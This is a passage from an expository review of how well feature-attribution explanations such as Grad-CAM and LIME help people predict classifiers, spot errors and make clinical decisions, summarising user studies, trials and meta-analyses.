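If four words have equal shares of the attribution, the entropy is 2 bits and the Gini index is 0. If one word has 70% and the others have 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits and the Gini index rises to 0.45. Neither measure changes if the 70% moves from "superb" to "the". For images, both measures are also the same whether the high-scoring pixels form a patch or are scattered.

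People's ratings mostly measure plausibility. For example, the students Bhusal and colleagues surveyed put more trust in the less accurate networks.

People can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 950 participants, covering Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. After using an explanation method, participants rated their understanding of it at 3.8 on average, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The average dropped to 3.5 once they saw how they had scored on the task. They still valued explanations. Before switching to a classifier without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

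### Naming the target

A somewhat stronger test is to ask people to infer from a heat map which object the model was focusing on. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 participants, using maps from models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Each photograph contained at least two objects, and participants could choose one of two objects in the picture or "none of them". They then rated their confidence and, after learning the answer, how well the map conveyed it.

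The experiment compared five attribution methods with and without a correction that Bilgiç and colleagues designed. Accuracy, confidence and trust were higher with the correction.

Without the correction, a map for "sheep" in a photograph of a horse and a dog may highlight the dog. This happens because CLIP represents each text as a list of numbers, and the lists for related words overlap. If the list for "sheep" is 0.6 times the list for "dog" plus a remainder, then a map that depends linearly on the text contains 0.6 times the "dog" map. That much overlap is realistic, since the average similarity between ImageNet class names was 0.59. The correction removes what the target word's list shares with those of related words and computes the map from the remainder.

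This makes the target easier to guess, but perhaps partly by making the attributions less faithful. If the dog raises CLIP's score for "sheep", a faithful attribution for that score should highlight the dog, yet the experiment counts "none of them" as the right answer. A program that outlined any object named in the prompt would get a perfect score without using CLIP. Bilgiç and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests on CLIP, in which the correction slightly improved the results for three methods and made no real difference to a fourth.

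### Predicting what the classifier will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a classifier's output, and it is hard to achieve by accident. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after the input is edited.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four steps:

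1. Students studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the original 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The design avoids two common mistakes. An explanation of a test input may give away the classifier's output, so the forward test used different inputs for explanation and testing. A classifier is also usually right, so students could do well just by guessing the true label. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

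Without explanations, students predicted 63% of the outputs correctly for text and 71% for tabular data. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on tabular data (95% confidence interval 2 to 20) but by only 1 point on text (−9 to 11). None of the other four methods clearly helped on either dataset when the two kinds of test were combined. The tabular result is promising but not conclusive, because the study made ten such comparisons. If no method worked, there would still be about a 13% chance that at least one comparison would look this good.

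LIME may work better on tables than on text because a column means the same thing in every row. Someone who learns that education counts towards a prediction of high income can apply this to the next person, but a word's score in one sentence may not apply in another. LIME's scores for one film-review sentence were all below 0.04 in absolute value, so a reader could not tell from them that changing three of the listed words would turn the prediction from positive to negative.

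This difference did not appear in the ratings. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets (5.4 out of 7 on tabular data and 4.8 on text). For individual text explanations, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range allows for a small relationship, but the ratings clearly could not replace the test.

Maps can even make prediction worse. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, ran two experiments with a total of 150 crowd workers. The workers saw a misclassified ImageNet photograph and its correct label, then guessed the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some also saw five heat maps, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that searches for the most important region. In the better-controlled experiment, separate groups judged the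 same 200 photographs, and accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The other experiment gave 73% and 81%. The effect depended on the likely cause of the classifier's error:

| Likely cause | With maps | Without maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network used only part of the object | 57% | 52% |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 66% | 84% |
| Network went by the surroundings | 41% | 59% |

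The first two differences are not statistically significant. The incorrect options were random ImageNet labels, so workers who looked at the whole photograph could often pick out the label that resembled the object or suited the scene. The maps may have drawn their attention away from those clues, and seeing five at once may also have confused them.

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants because studies with people are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its full title that these simulators "can bypass explanations", so a correct prediction does not show that the explanation was informative. This is a good reason to include a control group that gets no explanation, whether the participants are people or models.

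### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The largest of these experiments shows how much the task matters. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) recruited 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images shown without attribution maps. While studying, each person saw only one kind of map, or none. One control group saw maps computed from the image alone.

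There were three tasks. The first classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. The second identified two plant families from leaves whose overall shape does not distinguish them. The third was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over no map:

| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
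| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Image-only map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85%* | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83%* | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74%* | 85%* | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75%* | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82%* | 83% | 54% |

Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with maps by the accuracy without them to get a usefulness score, which is 1.34 for Grad-CAM on the husky task. They infer from the results for image-only maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But on the leaves task, the group shown image-only maps did slightly better than the group shown no maps, so the evidence for this is weak.

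The best method also depended on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly the best on the husky task, perhaps because highlighting a large area is enough to show that the background matters. It was no longer ahead on the leaf task, where the clues are small details such as veins and edges.

Colin and colleagues measured each map's complexity by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the pattern was unclear for leaves, and complexity could not explain why every method failed on foxes.

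### Where the classifier looked and what it saw

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there, as in the earlier example of the bird's beak. When a map highlights the ears of both species, participants still have to work out which detail of the ears matters.

The husky classifier is much easier to work out because the difference between snow and grass is obvious once a participant notices that the map highlights the background. In the leaf task, non-experts did not know where to look, and the highlighted details differed enough for them to learn the rest themselves. Tables largely avoid the problem because the reader can see each column's value as well as its score.

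To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score designed to match human judgements. The maps tended to be less useful when the regions were more similar, and similarity was high for every method on the fox task. This supports the explanation, but with only three tasks, some other difference between them could be responsible.

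*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis by one of the same researchers, concludes that attribution maps are good enough for finding biases in simple cases but ineffective in complex ones. Fel's remedy is to extract the concepts a network uses, score each one's importance, and generate pictures of what it represents.

Concept explanations need testing with people too. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and tried to pick the matching explanation from five candidates, then described each concept they recognised in one or two words. Such a test can show that people recognise a concept, but not that they have named it accurately.

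### Spotting the classifier's mistakes

Users often only want to know whether to believe a classifier's output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw an attribution map. Others saw a map of the most prominent object, made by a separate program that didn't use the classifier, and another group saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. The test photographs included correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images.

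| Additional information | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

(Extremal Perturbation searches for the region that best supports the predicted class.)

The maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. People with maps then did 6 to 8 points better than a rule that accepts every label above a certain confidence, and about half of that gain came from the maps. But maps made without the classifier gave a gain in the same range, so participants may have benefited from seeing where the object was rather than from learning anything about the network.

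People did significantly worse on dog breeds with Extremal Perturbation maps than with no map. As Nguyen and colleagues say, attribution maps made human-AI teams worse than the classifier alone on this task. But people without maps also did worse than the confidence rule on ordinary dog photographs, so much of the problem was that most of them knew little about dogs. On adversarial dog images, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels. A map that highlights a dog's body looks reasonable whatever breed the network predicts.

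Kim and colleagues found the same difficulty with photographs of birds. They hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. We can't tell how much of the belief came from the heatmaps, because no group judged the predictions without them, but the heatmaps did little to help people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

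In another task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. They scored 71% when the network's prediction was right but 26% when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25%. When asked which class the network had predicted, they were right 54% of the time even when its prediction was wrong. The maps therefore contained some information about the network's prediction, but not enough to show that it was wrong. Similarly, in the Adebayo debugging study, people judged classifiers mainly by their labels rather than their attribution maps.

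### Does higher fidelity help?

Researchers usually develop attribution methods using automatic scores, assuming that better scores mean more useful explanations. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well three such scores correlated with people's accuracy in accepting or rejecting labels. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the other combinations of method and dataset had correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between automatic scores and people's confidence in the predictions.

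However, both studies used scores that compare a map with a human-drawn box around the object, and such scores are closer to measures of plausibility than of fidelity.

Colin and colleagues compared attribution methods' usefulness with their scores on the deletion test, which aims to measure fidelity. They found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. But the deletion test has the faults described earlier, and the methods' maps also looked different. The result shows that deletion scores are a poor guide to usefulness, but it doesn't show that fidelity itself is unhelpful.

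In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the fidelity of the attributions directly. They simulated both the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined the output. The inputs were graphs of a quantity over time, so the 200 participants had no familiar objects to recognise. The highlighted stretch of a graph overlapped with the stretch that determined the output by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 more, with highlights but no feedback.

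People predicted the classifier less accurately at 70% and 55% fidelity than at 100%, so fidelity matters. But accuracy didn't drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small improvement on a fidelity benchmark may therefore make no difference to users. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

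Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted the classifier's outputs much better than chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that someone has found the real rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. Users of real attributions rarely know whether their highlights are fully correct, so they cannot safely rely on their own sense of understanding.

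## Do attributions improve professional decisions?

Many participants in the studies of dogs and birds did not know enough about the subject to judge whether a highlighted detail mattered. A doctor reading an X-ray usually knows enough, and can compare a heat map with where the disease should show. But a map that looks right to doctors does not necessarily improve their decisions.

### Do heat maps mark the disease?

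Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven widely used attribution methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, such as lung lesions and an enlarged heart. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the methods' heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarises a comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark.

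The result of such a comparison depends partly on the score. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the hit rate, which is the share of images where the highest-scoring point falls inside an expert's outline of the disease. Another score, overlap, is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together. If a lesion covers 100 pixels, a map that marks 80 of them and nothing else has an overlap of 0.8, while a map that marks all 100 plus 100 pixels around them has an overlap of 0.5.

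A radiologist could reasonably prefer a map that overlaps less with the regions radiologists have marked. This may have happened in a 2026 audit of four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. The New Indian Express reports that MAIRA-2 ranked higher for overlap with the regions that radiologists had identified, but the two radiologists in a reader study rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that radiologists may want to see the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. Two readers are too few to establish a general preference. The models also generate text about an image instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so the results do not carry over directly to attributions for classifiers.

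The audit also found that the models located disease less well when the researchers removed diagnostic information. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the map could show where a disease usually appears without showing what led the model to diagnose it.

A heat map that misses the lesion may still be an accurate attribution, because the classifier may have ignored the lesion too. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an extreme case in its title. If a model answers without using the X-ray, no region of the X-ray would be correct to highlight. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines therefore tests the classifier and the attribution method together. To find out which is at fault, a tester could alter the lesion and the highlighted region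 separately and see which alteration changes the output, though this has the same difficulties as removal tests.

### A trial with biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is using the wrong evidence. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

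The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

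| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models harmed decisions much more than the standard model helped them, and the heat maps did not clearly reduce that harm. Adding the maps to biased predictions had an estimated benefit of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes both a small further loss and a benefit that would undo more than half of the damage. Adding maps to the standard model gained 1.5 points, and the two intervals in that row overlap heavily.

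According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these maps revealed the bias by explicitly highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Such a map would have been judged wrong if compared with a radiologist's outline of the diseased lung, although it correctly showed the model's shortcut. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to see the highlighted bone, realise that it indicated age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Colin and colleagues found the same problem with foxes, but here the mistake could affect treatment.

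### Accuracy, confidence and over-reliance

An explanation can improve average accuracy while making people worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Doctors accept 80% of its correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, and whenever they reject an output they choose the opposite diagnosis. They get 64 + 12 = 76 cases right. If explanations raise the acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, the doctors get 76 + 6 = 82 cases right but catch only 6 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12. In a trial that reported accuracy alone, the explanations would look like a success, and the harm would appear only if the model became less accurate.

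Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) separated these outcomes in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians. Attribution was by far the most common type of explanation, appearing in 37 of them. The table covers only the studies that measured an outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
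| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Over-reliance and safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Higher trust is good only if it is warranted, and few studies checked whether it was. In one that did, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. In another, explanations increased confidence in correct and incorrect predictions alike. Both studies with a positive safety result used explanations designed to prevent over-reliance, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments.

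The count for accuracy is also too favourable. In one study with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI (82.5% accuracy), then with a model's prediction (87.7%), then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map (88.5%). Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the further 0.8 points from the map were not statistically significant. Comparing only "no AI" with "AI and explanation" cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

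Two other studies that Ud Din and colleagues rated at low risk of bias were less encouraging. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations were harder to understand, left trust unchanged and made diagnoses less accurate. The evidence is thin overall, since 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer and only eight had a low risk of bias.

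Clinicians may also value an explanation because it agrees with them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared predictions of genetic syndromes from face photographs with and without saliency maps. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their diagnostic reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall performance. Doctors are unlikely to change a diagnosis because of an explanation that confirms it, and they may dismiss an explanation that contradicts it as a model error.

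### Differences between groups

Average results can conceal large differences between patients. If a model treats everyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia, the harm is confined to that age group, where clinicians most need the explanation to expose the shortcut. The same heat map method might be adequate for younger patients, whose predictions do not depend on the shortcut.

Fidelity can vary in the same way. As an invented example, suppose LIME-style explanations correctly predict how the classifier responds to a small change for 96% of 900 younger patients but only 70% of 100 older ones. The overall figure would be a high 93.4%, even though the predictions are wrong for 30% of the older patients. A hospital would need a separate figure for each group, and enough older patients in the test to estimate theirs.

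Ud Din and colleagues report that the effect of explanations on trust often depended on the type of explanation or the clinician's expertise. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, comprehension varied across six kinds of output and often differed from how well the doctors thought they understood them. A method that specialists can use safely may therefore need a new test before a hospital gives it to trainees.

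### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked beyond medicine, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

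Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This doesn't show that explanations have no effect, because the analysis compares experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and models, and it groups attributions with other kinds of explanation. But if explanations reliably helped people decide when to trust a model, we would expect some sign of it across this many experiments.

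Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. An explanation may not make up for a lack of skill if the person cannot assess it.

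The same researchers reached a somewhat different result for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This finding is exploratory, and other features of those experiments could account for the difference. It is also weak evidence about attribution, because a generative model's explanation is typically text that can add facts and arguments, while a heat map only marks parts of an input that the user can already see.

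### How much could an explanation help?

If an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad, or there may have been little to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to distinguish these in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They describe a decision by the possible actions a, the unknown state of the world s, and a payoff u(a, s) for each combination. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do without any information about the case, and with all the available information x:

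R₀ = max over a of [average u(a, s)]

R_X = average over x of {max over a of [average u(a, s) given x]}

The difference, R_X − R₀, is the most that information about individual cases can add for an ideal decision-maker.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Overall, 40% of patients are ill. Half of all X-rays show a shadow, and 70% of patients with a shadow are ill, compared with 10% of those without one.

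- Without the X-ray, ordering a biopsy for everyone pays 0.4 on average and ordering none pays 0.5, so R₀ = 0.5.
- With the X-ray, the best policy is to order a biopsy only if there is a shadow. This pays 0.7 for half the patients and 0.5 for the rest, so R_X = 0.6.

The potential improvement is 0.1. A heat map gives an ideal doctor who has already read the X-ray no further information about the patient, because it is computed from the X-ray and the model. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation that is a function of the input and the prediction. Anyone who expects an attribution to help therefore assumes that people do not extract everything from the information in front of them.

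That is usually a safe assumption. A doctor who overlooks half the shadows earns an average of 0.55. A heat map that highlighted every shadow could raise this to 0.6, a gain of 0.05, and no map could raise it further. People who start below R₀ can gain more than the potential improvement. A doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone earns 0.4, so reaching 0.6 would be a gain of 0.2. But telling the doctor that most patients are healthy would achieve half of that gain without a heat map. The ceiling also has to include any information the doctor has that the model lacks, such as physical examination results.

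The framework helps explain why explanations seemed to help people in one earlier experiment but not in another. People were poor at detecting fake hotel reviews on their own, so they had a lot to gain. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, most explanations contained almost no information they had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

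In the hotel experiment, LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), while control maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on highlighting the right words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully, or follow the model more often. Without the control maps, the whole 10-point gain would have appeared to come from the attribution method.

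This approach measures usefulness rather than fidelity, so an unfaithful map, like the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, could score well if it led people to better decisions. The approach also leaves out purposes that are hard to express as a payoff, such as giving a patient or a refused borrower grounds to contest a decision.

### How practitioners use explanations

Outside experiments, users rarely measure any of this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project for *Position*, a paper that calls for clearer foundations in research on explanations. Respondents could choose several answers:

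| Question | Answers (out of 34) |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Understanding patterns in data 20, increasing trust 20, debugging 18, complying with regulations 3 |
| Reason for choosing a method | Easy to implement or well documented 18, popular 16, backed by rigorous research 10 |
| Check on the explanation | Comparison with expert knowledge 15, sanity checks 13, quantitative measures 12, user study 4 |
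| Benefit | Significant 15, moderate 11 |

Feature attribution was the most popular type of explanation, used by 24 respondents, who named 16 techniques. Eight respondents had either not evaluated fidelity or assumed it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number reported a significant benefit.

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, favours plausible explanations. If the aim is to increase trust, an explanation that agrees with the expert will probably do so, even if the classifier does not deserve it. Debugging is different because a developer can confirm a suspected fault by changing the data or the model. The reported benefits for debugging may well be real, but a small survey of people who had chosen to use these methods is not enough to establish how often they occur.

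Published research has a similar gap. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. In this classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate fidelity, but only 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

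### Should doctors rely on post-hoc explanations?

The case against using attributions is strongest in bedside care, where a doctor sees one patient at a time, has little opportunity to test what a heat map implies, and may become more confident regardless of whether the model is right. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues shows how much harm can follow when the model is biased. On this view, hospitals should rely on evidence that a model is accurate for patients like theirs, including each relevant age group, and should not treat a heat map as a safeguard.

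Defenders point to faults that accuracy tests can miss. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital records. Inspection showed that the model treated a visit from a priest as a strong predictor of imminent death. Its predictions could be accurate on past records but fail in a hospital where religious visits follow a different pattern. The article argues that clinicians should help to evaluate models throughout their use because they are most likely to recognise such a problem.

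These arguments mostly concern different users, developers and doctors. A team reviewing the model can easily spot the priest's visit because it is a named column, and the team has time to investigate it across many patients. A doctor looking at a heat map of one X-ray has no named feature to check and no time to study other patients. Evidence that explanations help developers find faults therefore doesn't justify showing them to doctors during diagnosis. Nor are the disappointing trials with doctors a reason for developers to stop using explanations.

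Some researchers would avoid the choice by building the explanation into the classifier, as Rudin recommends. *MedicalPatchNet*, a self-explaining classifier that works on patches of an X-ray, was compared with an ordinary network on 14 chest conditions. It ranked a random image with a condition above one without it 90.2% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the ordinary network. At the thresholds used, however, it detected 76.3% of the cases with a condition, compared with 79.8%, so it missed about 35 more of every thousand such cases.
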